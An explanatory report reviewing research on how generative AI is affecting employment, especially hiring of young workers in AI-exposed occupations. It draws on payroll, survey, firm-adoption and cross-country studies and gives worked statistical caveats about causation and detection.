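Experiments leave out how employers respond to AI. Payroll records can fill this gap because they list each worker's employer, job and pay every month. If AI has begun to replace a group of workers, that group should shrink relative to others, though it is harder to show that AI is the reason.

### A gap of 19 per cent among young workers

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford University economists published in August 2025 and revised in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The sample covers millions of people up to June 2026.

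The economists sort occupations into five groups by exposure, using Eloundou's ratings, and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there would have been 110 if they had kept pace, but there were only 89. The shortfall is

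1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19 per cent

This doesn't mean that 19 per cent of the jobs disappeared. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread job losses across the economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, reports that the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has responded little so far.

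The declines occur mostly where people hand whole tasks to AI, judging by records of Claude use. Where people mostly work through a task with AI, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at applying written knowledge, such as textbook accounting, and worse at applying what people learn through practice. Beginners have more of the first kind of knowledge and less of the second. But experience may protect workers less in occupations with few college graduates, where the November 2025 version of the study found employment diverging by AI exposure up to age 40.

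If AI is the cause, it is replacing young workers in these occupations while leaving older ones unharmed or even complementing them. Total employment in an occupation could hide this, because a firm that replaces two juniors with one junior and one senior still has two employees.

### How the estimate has moved

The three versions of the study have headline figures of 13, 16 and 19 per cent. They look like a steady series, but the first two are not comparable with the third:

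| Version | Data up to | Method | Shortfall of young exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Most exposed occupations, with firm controls | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Most exposed against least exposed fifth, with firm controls | 16% |
| August 2026, applied to older data | July 2025 | Top two fifths against bottom three, no firm controls | 15% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Top two fifths against bottom three, no firm controls | 19% |

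The like-for-like change is therefore from 15 to 19 per cent in eleven months.

Firm controls compare workers within the same firm in the same month. If a bank freezes all hiring because its profits are down, the freeze affects exposed and unexposed jobs alike, so it doesn't change the estimate. The first version relied on this comparison for its 13 per cent figure. In the 2026 revision, after improvements to the data, these estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on technical choices. The new headline figure is simpler than the old ones but less protected against trouble at particular firms.

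The 16 per cent also looks slightly too high. The November 2025 paper's main estimate is a decline of 15 log points, or about 14 per cent. The 16 per cent matches the less exposed group's gain relative to the exposed one, which is a larger percentage because it is measured from a smaller base.

### Could something other than AI explain it?

Interest rates are one possible explanation, since firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. In Frank and colleagues' study, exposure to AI no longer had a significant effect after controlling for interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they control for exposure to rate increases, and that it kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the recent widening, but they may still explain part of the initial gap, since a firm that stopped training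 beginners in 2023 may take years to start again.

The gap persists without technology firms and computer occupations, so the technology industry's cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic can't fully explain it. Customer service is also among the most exposed occupations.

The gap also remains after controlling for remote work, which could have been another explanation for it. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, so firms might have sent the work abroad or avoided hiring beginners who need in-person guidance.

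Education is a bigger problem for the study. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so anything that hurts young graduates in general, such as more of them competing for the same jobs, could look like an effect of AI. When the economists control for education, the gap shrinks. It is unclear which estimate is right, because AI may hurt graduates by doing the work they trained for, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

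The timing is also less clear than it first seemed. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment in earlier years. They now acknowledge that some trends diverged before generative AI was widely used. They point out that by November 2022 exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline did more than reverse a pandemic boom. This answers the objection about the pandemic, but it doesn't rule out an older, slower decline. If exposed young workers had already been losing 2 per cent a year relative to others, the same trend would have produced a gap of 7 per cent by June 2026 even if AI had no effect.

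The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, and some of it reflects the US Census Bureau's recent changes to how it weights survey answers. ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers. According to Empirical Economics of AI, an online index of studies, the 2025 version also left out part-time workers and covered only firms present throughout the period, which excluded new firms, where some young people find their first job. Including firms that enter or leave the sample does not remove the gap.

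A 2026 study of government records by Tucker at the Census Bureau found that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, in adjusted data, some of these trends may have begun earlier.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. One of their reasons to suspect AI is that the decline affects young workers and occurs where people delegate tasks to AI, a combination that interest rates, education or remote work alone would not naturally produce. The decline among young workers is weak evidence by itself, since firms that need fewer people for any reason tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners first. The link to delegation is more specific to AI, but it depends on Anthropic's distinction between automating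 and augmenting use, which is blurred. It is fairly certain that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but how much of this AI has caused is unknown.

### Graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026

If employers are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, new graduates should have more trouble finding work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer students. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

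Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. 2026 was a reasonable year to check, because Fairlie and Wu expected it to be the first in which AI use at work was common enough to matter.

The official rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching, whom they call "sidelined". The broader rate was nearly two points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either. They also tested whether unemployment that year was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to how easily people can do the work remotely, and found some evidence of a link with remote work. This lends some support to an explanation that the Canaries study had seemed to rule out.

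### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays flat

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people employed in exposed occupations, with or without a degree, while Fairlie and Wu count graduates without a job, whatever occupation they hoped to enter. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop therefore lowers the first count but doesn't raise the second.

Here is an invented example with two classes of 1,000 graduates:

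| A few months after graduating | Class of 2025 | Class of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in an exposed occupation | 500 | 400 |
| Working in another occupation | 300 | 375 |
| Studying further or not looking for work | 120 | 147 |
| Unemployed | 80 | 78 |
| Unemployment rate | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Exposed occupations hire 20 per cent fewer graduates, but the unemployment rate doesn't change, because most of the graduates they no longer hire take different jobs or leave the labour force. Adding sidelined graduates to the rate would count some of those who leave, but not those who go back to university.

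Moves of this kind also widen the gap in the Canaries study. If exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young workers, and 10 move from the first group to the second, the first has 90 and the second 110. Exposed occupations then employ 18 per cent fewer young workers than the others, although everyone still has a job. The actual changes are similar, a fall of 11 per cent in exposed occupations and a rise of 10 per cent in less exposed ones. The real groups may differ in size, and total numbers don't show who moved where, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is correct, AI would be pushing young people into different work, perhaps worse paid, without leaving them unemployed.

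Unemployment can also stay low because fewer people leave their jobs or because the supply of workers shrinks. KPMG's *Hiring suffers a blow* (August 2026) described an American labour market in which firms were hiring and firing little, and demand for workers was falling along with supply. When both fall at the same rate, the unemployment rate need not rise.

### The smallest change a household survey can detect

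Fairlie and Wu's result could also reflect a real increase that was too small for the survey to detect. The smallest increase the survey can detect depends mainly on the number of people in the group.

Chance error in a count of n people is about √n, or 1/√n as a fraction of the count. Comparing two separate months multiplies this by √2. For a real change to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance, it must be about 2.8 times as large as the chance error:

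smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

Assume that a survey reaches 50,000 employed people a month, which is roughly the scale of the American one. With rough guesses for the size of each group, the results are:

| Group | Share of all workers | People in the survey | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25 in one occupation, such as programming | 0.1% | 50 | 56% |
| Aged 22–25 in a few related occupations | 0.5% | 250 | 25% |
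| Aged 22–25 in all highly exposed occupations | 2.5% | 1,250 | 11% |
| Everyone aged 22–25 | 8% | 4,000 | 6% |

More than half of all young programmers could lose their jobs before one month's survey reliably showed it. Averaging over a year helps less than it might seem to, because the survey interviews the same households several times. If a year's data contain four times as many different people as one month's, the smallest detectable change halves, to 28 per cent for the programmers. In real surveys, the smallest detectable changes are somewhat larger than those in the table, because members of a household tend to resemble each other and some answers are weighted more heavily than others.

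Comparing exposed with less exposed young workers adds the second group's chance error. With 1,250 people in one group and 2,750 in the other, the smallest detectable gap is about 13.5 per cent. The survey would therefore probably detect a gap of 19 per cent, but it would not detect the gap's growth from 15 to 19 per cent.

Unemployment among recent graduates is equally hard to measure. If the survey reaches 1,500 different graduates each summer and 8 per cent are usually unemployed, the smallest rise it can reliably detect, relative to the average of four earlier summers, is

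2.8 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,500 × 1.25) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

A rise from 8 to 9.5 per cent, which would leave almost a fifth more graduates unemployed, would go undetected about half the time. On these assumptions, Fairlie and Wu's finding is good evidence against a collapse in graduate employment but not against a moderate decline.

Payroll data have far less chance error because they cover millions of people. Their main weakness is that ADP's clients may differ from other employers, and collecting more records from the same clients doesn't correct that.

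Even the total number of jobs is uncertain. According to the American Action Forum's *The Household Survey Story of Employment*, the official survey of employers showed 506,000 more jobs in June 2026 than a year earlier, while the household survey showed employment falling by over a million.

### France and Germany

French data help to explain how hiring can fall so much further than employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a study published by the Banque de France in October 2026, followed permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for workers aged 21 to 29, as changes since November 2022:

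| Occupations | New permanent contracts | Permanent contracts ended |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | −28% | −23% |
| Least exposed | −7.5% | −6% |

The researchers estimate that the most exposed occupations lose about 75,000 hires a year. The number of jobs falls by much less, because fewer contracts are ending too. If employers had once started and ended 1,000 contracts a month, they would now start 720 and end 770, so the workforce would shrink by 50 a month rather than 280. People may be staying in their jobs because they see fewer openings elsewhere. The drop in hiring is still bad news for anyone looking for a first job.

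Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms. A 2026 report by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect because too little time has passed and few firms use it intensively.

In March 2026, the French national statistics office, Insee (2026), noted that employment in computer programming had been declining for two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry added was rising. It said the decline seemed to affect mainly young entrants. This pattern fits replacement better than a simple slump, because output should have fallen too if customers had stopped buying software. But firms could also have raised output with fewer people by sending work abroad or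 by getting more from staff hired in the boom.

In November 2026, the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, launched an indicator that compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. Its *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) reports that employment of young entrants is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment remains stable. A month earlier, *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran, 2026), from the German employment agency's research institute, had reported a similar result. It found that the negative effect on younger workers was growing but still small compared with business-cycle fluctuations.

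German employers rarely cite AI as a reason for not hiring beginners. ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of personnel managers surveyed by ifo and the job site Stepstone were not hiring any beginners. Only 4 per cent of those gave AI and automation as a reason, or about 1 per cent of all the managers surveyed. Managers may not notice AI's influence if their teams stop asking for juniors. Even so, with a figure this low, AI seems unlikely to explain most of the difficulty German beginners face.

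Findings from other countries are similar. An Irish government report covered by Gizmodo found that AI had changed hiring and entry more than it had displaced existing workers. The Bank of Canada, in *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA*, sees little evidence of a large effect but some signs that jobs in the most exposed occupations are harder to find. This agreement makes it unlikely that the American pattern is due to which employers use ADP, but it is less useful for separating the effects of AI from those of interest rates, which rose in all these countries at about the same time.

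### The missing white-collar jobs

Another method is to compare employment with what it would have been if an earlier trend had continued. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that works on retraining, did this for American white-collar jobs in November 2026. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. The researchers say the gap of 1.5 million comes from workers never being hired, rather than from layoffs.

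White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for slightly less than half of the gap of 1.5 million jobs between white-collar employment and its trend. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if employment had followed the trend, and their number is very sensitive to how the trend is estimated. If the underlying growth of white-collar work had slowed by two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for instance because the population was ageing, the entire gap would disappear.

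The timing does not point clearly to AI either. Employment began to fall less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

In their data on job adverts, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021 in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. The decline is small, but it affects beginners, as in the payroll studies. It could also cause a shortage of experienced workers later, because fewer people would get the first jobs in which they gain experience.

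RAISE US has a stake in the estimate because a large gap strengthens the case for the programmes it runs, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong. RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

### Trackers

Several research groups now update such figures regularly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs the *Canaries Dashboard* with ADP's research arm as part of its AI Economic Indicators. The dashboard breaks down employment by experience and AI exposure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their study's main results there every month. In *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, ADP's chief economist, Richardson, describes it as close to real time. Monthly updates can show whether the gap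 is growing, but they can't resolve the doubts about its cause, because each uses the same kind of comparison.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how much the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release and compares this with the years when computers and the internet spread. It uses the household survey to calculate the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. In its first report, in October 2025, the mix was changing slightly faster than in those periods, but the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

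This index would show a broad upheaval but would barely change in response to the decline the Canaries study describes. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2.5 per cent of the workforce and their number falls by 11 per cent, the index rises by at most about 0.3 points. If firms hire older people for the same occupations instead, it doesn't rise at all. The Yale index can therefore be accurate in showing little change even if the Stanford study's alarming findings are also accurate.

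Frequent updates also produce false alarms. Testing each of the 140 German occupations separately, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would produce about seven significant changes on average even if nothing had happened. Anyone using a tracker to date the shift should decide in advance which groups to watch and how long a change must last before it counts.

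## Firms that adopt AI, and what employers and workers report

Payroll studies assign AI exposure scores by occupation, so an accountant at a firm that bans AI gets the same score as one at a firm that uses it heavily. If AI is replacing accountants, accountant employment should fall mainly at firms that use it. Researchers can check this if they know which firms adopted AI and when, and several groups have recently obtained this information from software licences, official surveys, job adverts or company spending.

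### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do already differed from those that don't. For example, *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that firms in Denmark were more likely to adopt AI if they were larger or had better digital infrastructure.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. The paper studies the adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 mostly large firms that employ 38 per cent of American programmers. Firms that later bought Copilot had hired heavily in 2021 and slowed down in 2022, before it went on sale to companies in January 2023. Relative to firms that never bought it, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1 per cent after ChatGPT's release, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7 per cent.

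The hiring boom of 2021 makes the same data seem to show both that AI destroys jobs and that it creates them. Later hiring looks low compared with the boom, which suggests job losses, but the people hired during the boom are still on the payroll, which suggests job gains.

### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon got around this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already used GitHub to manage their code, and each had set the date of its next review before Copilot launched. Buying new software at a large company requires lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, and a review already brings them together. Firms with earlier reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner, for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for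 theirs.

Monthly technical hiring at the reviewed firms was 7.6 per cent lower. Only about a fifth of them had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on that fifth must have been much larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell by 29 per cent, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. Layoffs and resignations did not change. Total technical headcount also did not change in the first year, since 16 fewer hires a quarter is less than 0.2 per cent of an average workforce of about 8,000.

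Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Firms became choosier about experienced engineers, whose average experience rose by 1.3 years. Junior hiring did not clearly fall in technical jobs that involve less coding. In experiments, beginners usually gain the most from AI, but these firms responded to the gains by hiring fewer beginners.

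Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff, so budget cycles and general hiring freezes are unlikely explanations. This is the best evidence so far that adopting AI reduces junior hiring, but it covers only one product and ends in June 2025, before coding agents were common in large companies. It also can't show whether the juniors found work at other firms.

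AI adoption explains only part of the decline in technical hiring. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of the workforce between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to conditions that affected both adopters and non-adopters.

### Separating growth from changes in tasks

An adopting firm may need more of every kind of worker because it is growing, and at the same time fewer juniors because AI does their tasks. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, separate these effects with a model. In simplified form, with wages unchanged, it gives

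change in employment of a group ≈ firm-wide productivity effect + change in the group's task content

The productivity effect is the same for everyone at the firm. Task content is the share of the firm's work that the group does. Displacement lowers that share, and reinstatement raises it.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink applied this to 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI. To reduce the selection problem, they compared adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. A Brazilian subsidiary, for example, may get AI because its parent company uses it, regardless of conditions in Brazil. But if a company reorganised worldwide, adopting AI and cutting junior posts at the same time, the cuts would still look like an effect of AI.

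The junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of firms that adopted AI, mainly because senior employment grew rather than because junior employment shrank. Total employment seems to have grown modestly. Senior employment shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, while junior employment may have shifted away from them.

Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that at companies adopting AI, senior employment rose by 6.7 per cent over five years and junior employment fell by 3 per cent, which lowered the junior share by 1.9 percentage points. At those rates, a company that started with 30 juniors and 70 seniors would end up with about 29 juniors and 75 seniors, and roughly two thirds of the fall in its junior share would come from the additional seniors.

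These employment figures fit several combinations of growth and task changes:

| Productivity effect (assumed) | Change in juniors' task content | Change in seniors' task content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0% | +6.7% |
| +3% | −6.0% | +3.7% |
| +8% | −11.0% | −1.3% |

The gap between the groups is 9.7 points in every row because subtracting one group from the other cancels out the productivity effect. In the last row, AI is taking over seniors' tasks too, and the number of senior jobs rises only because the firm is growing fast. If that growth stopped, the number would start to fall. Choosing between the rows requires more information, such as how much output grew. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's decomposition tentatively suggests modest productivity gains, which would mean the upper rows are closer to the truth. AI would then have reduced the work available to juniors and increased the work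 for seniors.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) also identified adopters from job adverts, by looking for roles that involve introducing generative AI at the firm. In their data on 65 million American workers, junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment changed little. This method can miss adopters, because a firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its existing staff may never mention AI in an advert, and a firm that isn't hiring has no adverts to search.

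### Two Danish studies with different answers

Denmark's official survey of firms' technology has asked about AI every year since 2022, so it shows which firms first used AI in 2023. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) linked the survey to monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They extended each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its employment later departed from that trend.

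By late 2025, employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen about 11 per cent further below its trend than employment at comparable firms that did not use AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 per cent below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The small firms hired less but did not lay off more people. Across all adopters, employment was about 25 per cent below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7 per cent below in others. Wages did not respond to AI adoption.

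Small adopters employ too few people for this to affect national employment much. If they employed 4 per cent of all workers, for instance, a 15 per cent shortfall would amount to 0.6 per cent of national employment, even if none of the missing workers found jobs elsewhere. Industries exposed to AI did lose employment relative to others, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that relative loss to adoption.

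In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had found no effect in the same country. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. Earnings and hours changed by about the same amount for chatbot users and non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their hiring or employment either, even for young workers.

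Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, where *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports a gap of 19 per cent. But the Danish decline was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't. This is some evidence against the view that employers are using AI to replace beginners, although AI can also hurt firms that don't use it, for example by causing them to lose customers.

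Timing explains part of the difference between the Danish studies. The gap Bonin and colleagues found was only about 6 per cent after two years and nearly doubled by late 2025, after Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. But even 6 per cent seems too large to fit Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates. The studies also define adoption differently. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 40 per cent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, so their two groups of workplaces differ less in chatbot use than the word "adopter" suggests. Many respondents in a survey of workers also come from large workplaces, where Bonin and colleagues found no gap.

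The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose adopters grew by 5 per cent a year before 2023 and other firms by 2 per cent, and both then grew by 2 per cent. A comparison that starts in January 2023 finds no difference in growth between the groups, but after three years adopters are about 8 per cent below their earlier trend, while other firms are still on theirs. This shortfall is a real loss only if the adopters' faster growth was not a temporary boom and would have continued.

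This is the main weakness of the central bank's result. The trend rests on two unusual years after the pandemic, and the gap widens roughly in a straight line, as it would if the trend were too steep. The adopters in Raymond and Dillon's study had a temporary boom of this kind. But a boom could explain the whole pattern only if it were concentrated in small firms and exposed occupations. Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect, since a firm may choose its use of AI and its staffing as parts of one strategy. In *Prompting Change*, their slides from June 2026, they estimated the gap after two years at about 8 per cent, or about 14 per cent when they gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

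### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Some American firms that have adopted AI seem to be hiring more. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records for 21,559 firms from Ramp, which handles company cards and bills. The third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee had 10.2 per cent more staff over the following two years than similar firms that adopted later. Entry-level employment rose by 12 per cent. Firms that spent less on AI showed no significant change.

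AI probably did not cause this growth. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and at first spent about $900 a month on AI, or $34 per employee. After two years, the estimated effect on headcount is 57 per cent, or about 15 additional people. AI spending of this size is more likely a sign that a firm was about to expand. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted, and a start-up that has just raised money will buy software and hire people at the same time. Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of this difference, but firms may still adopt AI just as they start to grow. Headcount also followed a significantly different path in three of the 11 months checked before adoption.

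AI may still affect employment partly through growth at the firms that adopt it. Hampole and colleagues found that productivity-driven growth at adopting firms offset much of the fall in demand for exposed occupations. But Restrepo points out that competitors may be losing work as adopters grow.

### Early evidence on AI agents

Most of these studies cover chatbots and coding assistants. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the effect of AI agents, which carry out multi-step work using other software. Its usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models. Agents' share of the text processed there rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

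Borri and colleagues counted a firm as more exposed if its share price tended to rise in weeks when agent use grew quickly. They then looked at job adverts after September 2025, when Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code. Over the next six months, adverts grew 4.7 per cent less at firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. Exposure did not predict adverts before the release. The difference was in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall.

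Share prices reflect what investors expect, though, and a firm can count as exposed on this measure without using any agents. More exposed firms were only about 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their financial filings over the next six months. The pattern for junior and senior jobs matches the studies of actual adoption, but this is weaker evidence that agents caused it than Raymond and Dillon's study of contract dates.

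### Three cents for a dollar of freelance work

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's records to compare how much firms spent on online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with how much they paid OpenAI and Anthropic, up to the third quarter of 2025. It covers firms that had bought work through these marketplaces before ChatGPT's release.

Stevens sorted the firms by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. In the most dependent group, this share later fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least dependent group, while the share going to the AI companies rose by 0.8 points. He estimates that firms in the most dependent group spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers, and that those in the next most dependent group spent $0.30 more.

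Even the lower figure is imprecise. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and Stevens's summary that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper implies $0.04 to $0.05. The ratio is also accurate only if AI took over all the work behind the relative fall in freelance spending. A firm that spent an unusually large share on freelancers in one quarter would probably have spent less later anyway, perhaps because a project ended or it hired the freelancer. Stevens notes that spending by the most dependent firms was already unusual in late 2021, before ChatGPT. The AI side of the ratio leaves out payments to Google or Microsoft for AI and the time employees spend directing it, because he could not count them.

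A small ratio would not show that AI replaces many workers. The ratio compares the cost of AI with the cost of the freelance work it may have replaced, but the number of jobs affected depends on how much work firms hand over to AI. Freelance marketplaces received only 0.66 per cent of all spending in Ramp's data in late 2021. Firms use them to buy short, clearly defined tasks and can stop buying without dismissing anyone, so AI may replace this work much more easily than the work of employees.

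Overall, however, the marketplaces' share of spending in the same data had fallen by about half a percentage point by the third quarter of 2025, while the AI companies' share had risen from zero to 2.85 per cent. Firms therefore added far more AI spending than they cut from freelance work, and most of the AI spending must have paid for something other than replacing freelancers. Stevens warns that his results do not show what happens to total demand for labour. Savings this large should also have a large productivity effect.

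### How many firms use AI

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms have adopted AI. Kharazian and colleagues collected these estimates from around the end of 2025:

| Survey | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, each firm counted equally | 18% |
| US Census Bureau, firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia | 69% |
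| American executives only | 78% |

The Census figure nearly doubles when large firms are given more weight, because they adopt AI more often. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It then began to ask about AI used in any business function, so a rise in reported adoption can come from the change in the question. From December 2025 to May 2026, its estimate stayed between 17 and 20 per cent. "Using AI" can mean anything from one employee using a chatbot to a redesigned department.

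Executive surveys show that adoption can be shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

### Reported job losses

Few employers say they have dismissed people because of AI, but the number is rising. In August 2026, 4 per cent of service firms told the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, that they had laid off workers because of AI in the past six months, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. No manufacturer reported such layoffs in either year. In a survey described in McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 14 per cent of respondents in 2026 said AI had reduced their organisation's headcount. Headcount can also fall when a firm doesn't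 replace people who leave, which may explain part of the difference.

Employers' plans are a poor guide to what they will do. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected workforce reductions over the next year, more than twice the share that reported them a year later. In 2026, 39 per cent expected reductions over the next year. Swezey (2026), in *AI poised to tilt job market leverage toward older workers*, reports that more than 40 per cent of chief executives planned to cut junior roles within two years, though fewer may actually do so. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7 per cent over three years.

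Workers also report few losses. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, 6 per cent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 per cent reported a promotion they believed was related to AI.

These numbers don't show that AI created twice as many jobs as it destroyed. Dixon surveyed only people who had a job, so the survey missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking. If two in five of those who lost their jobs were still out of work, the true share would be about 5 per cent, not 3. The 3 per cent is also fewer than 40 people in the sample, so a few mistaken answers would change it noticeably.

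Fears about AI far exceed the effects described in these reports. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker saw a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 27 per cent of employed people agreed that AI was affecting their own job or career opportunities, and 47 per cent disagreed. Most groups nevertheless thought it was affecting the job market as a whole.

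### Why employers and workers may name the wrong cause

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. A company that cuts staff because sales are weak, or because it overhired in 2021, may impress investors more by presenting the cuts as progress with AI. A company may also lay people off to pay for AI projects, in which case AI is a cause of the layoffs even though it does none of the work those people did.

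Other employers may prefer not to mention AI because they fear bad publicity or want their remaining staff to cooperate in using it. Some don't know that AI is the cause of their job cuts. If a translation agency's clients start using AI themselves, the agency loses orders and lays off translators. Its manager would truthfully report weak demand, and the agency would count as a non-adopter in a study of firms.

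Workers know even less about why they were laid off. According to 4 Corner Resources, a staffing company, only 1 per cent of laid-off workers in a February 2026 Gallup survey named AI or automation as the main reason. The most common answer was restructuring, at 15 per cent, which could include layoffs caused by AI. Counts of layoffs attributed to AI could therefore overstate or understate how many people it has displaced.

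### Jobs that nobody advertises

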